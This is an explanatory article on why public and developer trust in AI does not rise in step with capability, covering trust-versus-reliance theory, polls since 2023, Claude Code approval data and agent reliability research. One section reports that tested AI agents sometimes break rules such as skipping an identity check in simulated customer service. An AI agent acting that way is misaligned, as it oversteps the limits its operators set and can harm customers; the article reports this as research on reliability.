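# Why Trust in AI Does Not Move in Step with Capability

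## What trust, capability, reliability and reliance mean

Trust in artificial intelligence is a person's attitude that an AI system will help them in a situation where they could be harmed if it does not. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study it because it affects how people use these systems and often does not match what the systems can do. People do not always trust a more capable system more, and they sometimes trust a poor one more than its performance justifies. Most of the vocabulary used to study trust in AI comes from earlier research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers.

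People can trust automation more or less than its capability warrants. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions are still standard in the field, opens with examples of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which put the benefits of the machinery at risk. Engineers call the pilots' and the crew's error misuse of automation, and the mill operators' error disuse.

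### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. Vulnerability matters because someone with nothing at stake hardly needs to trust the agent. Asking a chatbot for the dose of a medicine therefore requires more trust than asking it for a limerick.

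Other scholars had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to act, or a state of being at risk. To sort these out, Lee and See borrow a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this sequence. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, or letting the system act, whatever the person may feel about it. The distinction matters because behaviour also depends on workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own skill.

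How much people use an automated aid doesn't reliably show how much they trust it. Suppose a control-room operator has two aids. She doubts the one that diagnoses faults, but when thirty alarms go off together she follows its advice because she has no time to read the instruments herself. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) notes that an operator under a very high workload is likely to rely on an assistant even without trusting it. The operator fully trusts her other aid, which adjusts the valves, but on a quiet night she turns them by hand because setting up the aid would take more effort than it saves.

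People can also rely on human colleagues without trusting them. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, point out that an employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal, or because the employee has no alternative. A worker whose employer requires her to use an AI assistant may likewise use it without trusting it, so usage figures are weak evidence of trust.

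Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that studies measure appropriate trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI's predictions. Asking people directly about their trust is also difficult. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the United Kingdom each judge 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, and the participants could barely separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy. The concepts are still distinct, but a questionnaire answer recorded as "trust" may be a guess at accuracy.

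People over-rely on a system when they accept output they should have rejected, and under-rely on it when they reject output they should have accepted. Warranted reliance is the amount that gives the best expected result, given the system's reliability, the stakes and the effort that checking takes.

### What trust rests on

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system and its makers that would justify a person's trust. Mayer and colleagues reviewed the many lists of such properties that earlier authors had proposed for human relationships, and reduced the properties to three.

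Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence within a specific domain. A brilliant analyst may deserve trust with technical work but not with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusting person believes the other wants to do them good, aside from any profit motive. Integrity means the other keeps to principles the trusting person finds acceptable, so a firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would lack integrity in the eyes of most customers.

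A person's ability, integrity and benevolence can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues imagine a junior employee considering a possible mentor who is highly capable and known for integrity. The employee may still hesitate to confess a mistake, because the mentor has no particular attachment to her and might use the information to benefit the company at her expense. A kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works could also harm her career.

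Capability matters only to the part of trust that concerns ability. A company can double its model's score on a medical knowledge test without giving anyone a new reason to think the company will handle their records honestly. If a patient's doubts are about her records, her trust may not change even if she has noticed the improvement.

Lee and See applied the scheme to machines by asking what people need to know about automation. Performance information describes what the automation does and corresponds to ability. Process information describes how it works and corresponds to integrity. Purpose information describes why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended, and corresponds to benevolence. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) finds that ability transfers reasonably well to AI, but that benevolence and integrity "sit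 uneasily with non-agentive software", and that some of what people feel under those headings may concern the company behind the product. The scheme still helps explain why trust is steadier in some cases than in others. Drawing on studies of human relationships, Lee and See report that trust based on several grounds can be robust, while trust based on only one can be volatile. For example, someone who trusts an assistant only because it has always been right has no other reason to trust it once it is wrong.

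Lee and See list both ability and reliability under performance, but it is useful to separate them for current AI. Capability is what a system can do, usually measured as its average success on a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the system does what it is capable of. Two assistants with the same average can differ in reliability if only one of them gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question.

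Predictability alone does not make anything trustworthy either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". His staff know exactly how he will react to bad news, so they will not bring it to him.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The usual standard for the right amount of trust is calibration. The idea comes from industry where, according to Benk and Sokol, the original problem was to help operators of automated systems decide when to rely on them. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, credit Muir (1987) with the definition that trust is calibrated when it corresponds exactly with a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough*, summarise Muir's advice that designers should make a system's trustworthiness easier to perceive, give users explicit criteria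 for judging it, help them decide which functions to hand over, and correct the parts of their trust that are badly adjusted.

Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a chart, with the automation's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. The area above the line is overtrust, which leads to misuse. The area below it is what they call distrust and later authors often call undertrust, which leads to disuse. Identifying overtrust therefore requires knowing the system's capability as well as the person's trust score. Beltrão and colleagues propose treating the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. That answer is a good reason to look further, but it could be fully justified if the system is capable enough.

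Calibration has another meaning in machine learning, and the two are easy to confuse. Model confidence calibration is a property of the model, and describes how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70% is well calibrated in this sense, but a user who ignores the figure and believes every answer still overtrusts it.

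Lee and See add resolution to describe how trust responds when capability changes, which calibration alone does not cover. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is low, large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. They also add specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or state of the system. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function according to how well it works, while with low functional specificity they judge all functions by one general impression of the system. High temporal specificity means trust changes with the system's performance from moment to moment, as when a driver trusts a lane-keeping system less once snow has covered the markings.

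Specificity matters because an assistant can be more reliable on one task than on another. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on task A and 60% of the time on task B, but its user expects it to be right 80% of the time on any task. Her expectation is 15 percentage points too low for task A and 20 points too high for task B.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per 100 | 95 | 60 |
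| Errors the user expects per 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that occur per 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Result | Undertrust by 15 points | Overtrust by 20 points |

If she checks everything, she wastes most of her effort on A, and if she checks nothing, she lets through twice as many errors on B as she expected. If she brings the assistant four A tasks for every three B tasks, its overall success rate is exactly 80%. A researcher who compared that figure with her overall trust would conclude that she is perfectly calibrated, although she is wrong about both types of task.

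Now suppose that an update raises the assistant's score on B from 60% to 90%, and her general trust rises from 80% to 82%. Such a small change in trust after a large improvement is an example of low resolution. She trusts the assistant more than before but now undertrusts it on both tasks, by 13 points on A and 8 on B. A survey would show that her trust had risen, but not that her overtrust on B had turned into undertrust.

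Users can trust an AI system for some tasks more than others, which is called functional specificity. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and found that they trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising and least for entertainment and generating citations. One student said he had begun to trust it for gathering information until he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. The students' trust in particular tasks was not entirely separate from their overall trust, though. Confidence in ChatGPT's referencing, one of its known weaknesses, was the strongest correlate of overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch interpret this as a sign of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily. A correlation in a small survey cannot settle that, because students who trusted ChatGPT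 in general may have extended that trust to its references.

Calibration can be calculated only when somebody can mark the answers, as they did to arrive at 95% and 60%. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration assumes a known correct answer and a stable point of comparison, and that many decisions have neither. They describe a hiker whose AI tool correctly recommends the shorter of two paths. The path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool on distance, but that tells us little about whether she decided well. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for problems with clear boundaries, but object to applying it to medicine, law and personal advice without checking that its assumptions still hold.

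### Where a person's trust comes from

Two people can consider the same system with the same record and trust it differently. Hoff and Bashir, who extended Lee and See's work in 2015, divide trust into dispositional, situational and learned parts. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) describes dispositional trust as a person's tendency to trust automation regardless of the context or the system. The concept is adapted from Mayer and colleagues' "propensity to trust", a stable trait that matters most before a person has any information about the other party.

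People who tend to trust are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured how well people detected an automated system's failures. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they say this needs more study.

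Situational trust varies with the circumstances. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies Hoff and Bashir's model to programming tools, lists external influences such as the system's type and complexity and the task's difficulty, and internal ones such as mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about a system, and has an initial and a dynamic part. The initial part exists before the first use and draws on the brand's reputation, technical knowledge and experience with similar systems. Researchers call it trust transfer when someone carries trust or distrust in this way from one task, system or model version to another. The dynamic part develops during use, as the person sees how well the system performs.

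A new model can change learned trust quickly, and it affects the dynamic part most directly. It can do little to change a person's disposition to trust, and it does not reduce their workload on the day they first try it. Even learned trust depends on whether the person uses the assistant. Someone who uses it every day can notice within a week that it has stopped inventing references. Someone who gave up on it two years ago bases their trust on what they remember of the old version and what they hear about the new one until they try it again.

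## What people say and what they delegate: the record since 2023

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which was 125.8 for GPT-4 (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026).

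Unlike these curves, the results of most trust surveys moved by a few percentage points, some up and some down, while the number of people using AI grew quickly. They also depend heavily on what the pollster asks people to trust.

### The American public

Americans noticed some of the improvement. In 2023 and again in 2026, Gallup and Bentley University asked whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share answering "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. The share answering "about as well" rose, while the share answering "better" hardly changed, except for help with homework, where it rose from 26% to 29%. Opinion of AI's hiring recommendations did not change, and Americans on the whole still think AI does worse than people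 on every task Gallup asked about in both years.

In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Over the three years from 2023 to 2026, both trust in businesses and opinion of AI's abilities rose. Gallup compares opinion of AI's abilities only between those two years, so its figures cannot show which way that opinion was moving when trust fell in the last year. They do show that a better opinion of AI's abilities than in 2023 was not enough to keep trust in businesses rising.

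The drop was especially steep among adults under 30. Their trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. They are also the age group most likely to use AI. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 73% of them used AI at least occasionally in their personal lives in November 2025. In the same poll, 55% of them had some or a lot of trust in the information AI provides, as high a share as in any other age group. Yet they seem less willing than most Americans to trust the businesses that deploy AI.

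Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how much of the time they can trust the information AI generates. In March 2026, 21% answered "almost all of the time" (3%) or "most of the time" (18%), compared with 22% in April 2025. Over the same eleven months, the share of Americans who had used AI tools for research rose from 37% to 51%, for analysing data from 17% to 27%, and for creating images from 16% to 24%. Quinnipiac changed some of the other activities on its list between the two polls, which may have affected the answers, but research was on both lists and its 14-point rise is probably too large for that change to explain.

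The headline of The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* wrongly reports a fall in trust, although the article itself calls the trust figures "virtually unchanged". The poll reached 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so a one-point drop is not evidence that trust fell. Even the rise in people who "hardly ever" trust AI's information, from 24% to 27%, is within that margin. More people did expect harm from AI. In March 2026, 55% thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44%. Someone can come to expect more harm from AI without thinking that its answers have become less accurate.

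Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on September 30, found that the share of Americans who expect harm from AI was little changed at 53%, and that 24% have some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. The 24% is close to the 21% from March, but it measures trust in the companies' leaders rather than in AI's information.

The wording of the answer options matters as much as the subject of the question. NORC found that 50% of Americans had trust in information from AI, more than twice Quinnipiac's 21%. But only 5% chose "a lot of trust", while 45% chose "some trust". Quinnipiac's nearest equivalent to "some trust" is "only some of the time", which 49% chose, but its 21% figure excludes them. Both polls may well reflect the same lukewarm public. Comparing levels of trust between polls is therefore unsafe, and following one question over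 time is much safer.

NORC also found that people who use AI more trust it more. Among daily users, 80% said they had some or a lot of trust in it, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never use it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence. If that were the whole explanation, trust should have risen nationally in 2025, because many people became more familiar with AI. Between April and November, the share of daily users rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% to 38%. Applying NORC's trust levels to the mix of usage in each month gives an expected overall trust level of about 43% in April and 50% in November.

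NORC asked about trust only in November, so its data can't test whether using AI raises trust. Quinnipiac's polls cover those months and show no rise. The people who took up AI in 2025 may already have trusted it more than other non-users did, so their first use would not have changed the national average. Or using AI may have raised trust while something else, such as bad news about AI, lowered it by the same amount. A poll that questions new people each time can't distinguish between these explanations.

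Trust did fall in polls by Morning Consult, a commercial polling company, that asked Americans how much they trust AI without specifying a use. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) shows that the share who do not trust it at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, while the share who trust it a lot or some fell from 44% to 37%. Chatbot use was rising at the time, from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Respondents asked only about "AI" could be rating a chatbot's answers, the companies or the outlook for jobs, so it is hard to know which of these the fall reflects.

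Pew Research Center's survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 also found that 49% use chatbots, up from about a third in 2024, as The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports. According to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information and 38% of employed adults use them at work, but only 13% get news from them. Yet 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. Pew also asked adults who don't use chatbots why they don't, and 60% said they weren't interested. Whether people use chatbots is therefore weak evidence of whether they trust them.

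### Other countries

Employees in some countries report far more trust in AI than those in others. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford's yearly AI Index, draws on a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In 2025, 58% of employees worldwide used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly, and 53% said they trusted it for work. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% used it regularly, and trust was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it, and between 40% and 48% trusted it.

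The Melbourne survey has two weaknesses. It was online, so it over-represented young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, although the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. Its questions about trust were also close to questions about behaviour. The researchers asked whether employees rely on AI outputs to inform decisions, and whether they are comfortable sharing the information AI tools need. If trust is measured partly by reliance, countries where people use AI more will almost automatically show more trust.

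High trust in AI at work can coexist with growing unease about it. In Ipsos surveys of about 30 countries, which Stanford HAI also reports, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who say these products make them nervous also rose, to 52%. Nervousness grew most in India, by 14 points, even though Indian employees were among those who trusted and used AI most at work.

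Morning Consult's figures for ChatGPT are more comparable across countries because everyone was judging the same product. Laughlin reports net trust, the share who trust ChatGPT to do the right thing minus the share who don't. Between April 2025 and April 2026, it rose by 11 points in Indonesia, 9.9 in India and 8.2 in Brazil. It fell by 1.4 points in the United States, 3.1 in Canada and 6.5 in Australia. Laughlin describes falling trust as a problem of the English-speaking world, although net trust rose by 4.6 points in the United Kingdom.

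OpenAI's new models reached all of these countries, so better models alone cannot explain why trust rose in Indonesia and fell in Australia, though a model can improve more in one language than in another. The wording "do the right thing" can also lead people to judge OpenAI's conduct along with ChatGPT's answers.

### Software developers

Developers are a useful group to study because they took up AI early and can often test its output by running the code. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, surveys them every year. Its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) puts the share using AI tools at 44% in 2023 and 62% in 2024, and its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) puts it at 79%.

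Their trust, by contrast, fell by ten percentage points in a year. In 2025, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output and 46% distrusted it. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that 43% trusted it in 2024.

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), a blog post about the same survey, gives a lower figure for trust: 29%, down from 40% "in previous years". In the detailed 2025 results, 3.1% of respondents "highly" trusted the output and 29.6% "somewhat" trusted it, or 33% together. The blog post's 29% looks like the "somewhat" group alone, with the decimal cut off. Leaving out a small "highly trust" group could also explain why its 40% is about three points below the 43% for 2024. Stack Overflow doesn't explain the difference, so this is an inference, but the blog post also swaps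 two other percentages from the survey, and 33% is the safer number to use. Trust fell by ten points in the survey results and by eleven in the blog post.

The developers' most common complaint, shared by 66%, was about AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite". People learning to code were more likely to highly trust AI output (6.1%) than developers who had worked for more than ten years (2.5%).

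In Stack Overflow's table for 2025, 41% of professional developers called AI tools bad or very poor at complex tasks, and 29% called them good or very good. Yet Stack Overflow writes that the share who believed the tools struggled with complex tasks fell from 35% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. That sentence appears to describe the wrong group, so it can't serve as evidence that developers shared the general American view that the tools were getting better.

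The survey's respondents also choose to take part, and Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Almost as many people answered the 2025 trust question as the question about use, so the trust results include developers who don't use AI tools. A fair comparison with 2024 requires that the same mix of people answered in both years. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest, because it sells what it calls human-verified knowledge and its blog post presents developers' distrust of AI as a reason to need it.

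Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) came out on October 6 with 30,903 responses. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that only 17.2% of developers now use no AI tools. Nearly half of respondents trust AI when they can verify its work, and 6.6% trust it for important decisions, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026).

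Neither figure can extend the series that fell from 43% to 33%, because the questions were different, but they do indicate some of the conditions developers attach to trust. Lee and See's definition of trust involves vulnerability, and a developer who checks the code before using it is not very vulnerable to its mistakes. So much of what these developers describe is a willingness to use AI where little trust is necessary. Almost none of them trust it where a mistake would do lasting damage.

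### What people hand over

People set similar limits when pollsters ask what they would let AI decide. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% of Americans have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans and parole. Developers also distinguished between tasks in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey. While 29% had no plans to use AI for writing code, 76% had no plans to use it for deploying and monitoring software, where a mistake can reach customers.

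In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked people who should read medical scans if AI had proved better at it than doctors. The Decoder reports that 81% wanted AI and a human doctor together, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only AI. These answers show a limit on what people would delegate, but they don't show that people disbelieved the AI. Some of the 81% may have thought that two readers catch more than one.

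All of these are statements about what people would do, and records of what they actually do are rarer. The largest published set comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its programming agent, Claude Code, reads files, edits code and runs commands on the user's computer. By default it asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Claude models used through other companies' software.

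New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, a turn being the work Claude does between one instruction and the next. These extra interruptions don't necessarily indicate less trust. Anthropic offers the reasonable explanation that new users approve each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. The figures don't show how well experienced users spot problems.

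The longest turns also grew longer. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before dipping slightly. The median stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so the finding applies to a very small share of the work.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic argues that the rise was too smooth to be explained by better models alone, which should have produced a jump with each release. It suggests that users were also gaining trust and setting harder tasks while the product improved. The paper concludes that "the latitude granted to models in practice lags behind what they can handle", a gap Anthropic calls a deployment overhang.

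The evidence that people delegate less to Claude than it can handle is weaker than it seems. Anthropic compares Claude's longest runs, at 45 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic notes, METR's figure is the time a human would need, and an agent may need far less. If Claude can do five hours of human work in 45 minutes, its longest runs already use all the capability METR measured. By METR's estimate, Claude would also fail half of these tasks, so a user who won't leave it alone with one may be showing good judgment.

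A smooth curve also doesn't rule out an effect of better models. Users don't all switch to a new model at once, which would spread any jump over several weeks. jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a vendor's analysis of agent use, reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 lengthen the time agents can spend on long tasks. How long Claude runs also depends on how often it stops to ask questions, which it does on complex tasks more often than users interrupt it. A model that asks fewer questions will run longer even if users trust it no more than before.

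The rise in automatic approval has several possible causes besides growing trust. One is that the new users and the experienced users are different people. According to Anthropic, the data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. The study appeared about five months later, so a person had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always approve everything automatically and 80 never do. If 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the rate rises from 20% among new users to 40% (16 of 40) among experienced ones without anyone changing their mind.

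The default setting is another possible explanation. Claude Code starts out asking for approval, so some newcomers who would happily let it run may not yet have found the option or bothered to change it. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it.

Experienced users may also be better at giving instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task by reading transcripts, so the ratings are approximate. Claude took about twelve actions per instruction from an expert, compared with about five from a novice. The difference remained when Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the value of the task, the user's occupation and the model family. Expert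 sessions also reached verified success, such as passing tests, more than twice as often as novice sessions. Experts may delegate more just because they can describe precisely what they want and recognise whether they got it.

Users in these sessions also delegated selectively. They made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A programmer who automatically approves every command may still be choosing the goal, the approach and when the work is finished.

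Together with the Stack Overflow survey, these results show how much trust and delegation can differ. Developers with more than ten years of experience trust AI output least, yet people with more expertise in a task delegate more of it to Claude with each instruction. The two studies measure different things, since a senior engineer can be a beginner in an unfamiliar programming language. But the same person could belong to both groups, distrusting AI output in general while delegating a great deal of work that she knows how to check.

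Anthropic has an obvious interest in concluding that people are holding back a model that could safely do more. It earns more when customers let Claude do more work, and it argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. The Decoder observes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also say models can already do more than people ask of them. These interests are a reason to separate Anthropic's claim from what it counted, which is approvals, interruptions and minutes. They don't make those figures wrong, and no outsider could have collected them.

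### Different objects of trust

The four American or developer surveys that repeated a question about trust asked people to trust four different things.

| Pollster | What people trust, or don't | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI-generated information, most or almost all of the time | 22% (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) |
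| Laughlin, for Morning Consult | AI in general, a lot or some | 44% (August 2025) | 37% (May 2026) |
| Stack Overflow | The accuracy of AI output in developers' work | 43% (2024) | 33% (2025) |

One person could give a different answer to each question without contradicting herself. A developer might believe most of what a chatbot tells her about history, distrust the code it writes, and have no faith in the businesses that deploy it. An average of the four rows would mean very little, and so would a headline that reports one of them as "trust in AI".

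None of the surveys can identify overtrust or undertrust either, because none of them records how accurate the AI was on the questions people asked it. If the models improved while people's trust stayed the same, some people behind Quinnipiac's flat trend may have stopped overtrusting AI while others began to undertrust it.

People may also not know how much the models have improved. According to Stanford HAI, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI experts with the American public on 68 forecasts. On the forecasts about capability, the two groups agreed only 9% of the time, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. Yet 51% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. Someone can sense that AI is advancing quickly and still have an outdated idea of what it can do on a particular task.

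To test whether trust changes with capability, researchers would need to follow the same people through a change of model, ask them about one task at a time, and grade the model's answers on that task. The Claude Code data come closest because Anthropic knows which model each person used and what they allowed it to do, but the data do not show whether those approvals were justified.

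## How much reliance a given capability warrants

Whether users are right to approve everything Claude Code does depends on how often it makes mistakes, how much harm the mistakes do and how much work it takes to find them. Because all three matter, the reliance a model warrants can stay the same even when it makes fewer mistakes.

### Capability without reliability

Most benchmarks report a model's average success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months up to mid-2026, as tool-using agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors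 in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions.

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with a reworded request, a failing tool or a change in data format. Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will be right. Safety covers how often it breaks rules, for example by skipping an identity check, and how much harm results. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

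Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The models' confidence became clearly better calibrated, and the most recent models broke far fewer rules. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they can solve a task in more ways.

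To measure the consistency of outcomes, they take the share of attempts at each task that succeeded, p, and calculate:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task the agent solves every time scores 1, and one it solves half the time scores 0. If it solves a task 90% of the time, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. Its chance of solving that task five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

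Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different consistency scores. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 40, while another has a 60% chance of solving each task. The first scores 1 and the second 0.04. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks it fails and do those themselves.

The formula also gives a score of 1 to an agent that always fails a task, so the score can stay flat while the agent improves. An agent whose success rate on a task rises from 10% to 90% scores 0.64 both times. Consistency barely moved over two years, so people still can't count on getting the same result twice, but they may have benefited from better models in other ways. Rabanser and colleagues also tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. Their published version corrects a mistake in how an earlier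 draft calculated outcome consistency, so scores quoted from that draft may be wrong.

METR's time horizons also show how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours 59 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the task length falls to about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long.

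METR calculates the horizon for any success rate p from a fitted curve:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. Extrapolating along that curve gives a horizon of about 18 minutes at 90% success and about 20 seconds at 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The 18-minute figure is also doubtful because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A user therefore can't assume that a three-minute job is much safer to hand over than a half-hour one.

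The horizons are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would move the 50% and 80% horizons together, so it would not change the ratio between them.

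The ratio depends on how METR treats failures on very easy tasks. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at everything under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours, which reduced the ratio from about ten to about four. But Opus 4.6 did fail some of these tasks, and users probably check easy work least.

### A threshold for unchecked use

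The success rate a user needs depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that checking an answer takes k minutes and always reveals an error, and that an error she misses costs her L minutes more than one she catches. If the answer is right with probability p, using it unchecked loses her (1 − p)L minutes on average. That is less than the cost of checking when:

p > 1 − k/L

Suppose it takes two minutes to check a figure produced by an AI model. A wrong figure in the notes for an internal meeting might waste 20 minutes, so skipping the check saves time on average if the model's success rate is above 0.90. A wrong figure in a payroll run might take 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, to fix, which raises the threshold to 0.999. If a new model improves the success rate on both jobs from 0.85 to 0.95, skipping the check would save time on the meeting notes but not on payroll.

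| Success rate | Average loss per unchecked answer, meeting notes | Average loss per unchecked answer, payroll |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 minutes: check | 300 minutes: check |
| 0.95 | 1 minute: don't check | 100 minutes: check |

The person writing the notes should stop checking, but the payroll clerk should keep checking every run until the error rate falls more than fiftyfold, from 5% to below 0.1%. She is relying on the model exactly as much as she should, though a researcher who saw only that her behaviour hadn't changed might conclude that her trust had failed to keep up with the model's capability.

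Some mistakes about reliance also waste more time than others. The note-writer wastes one minute per answer if she goes on checking at 0.95, while the clerk loses an average of 98 minutes per run if she stops checking.

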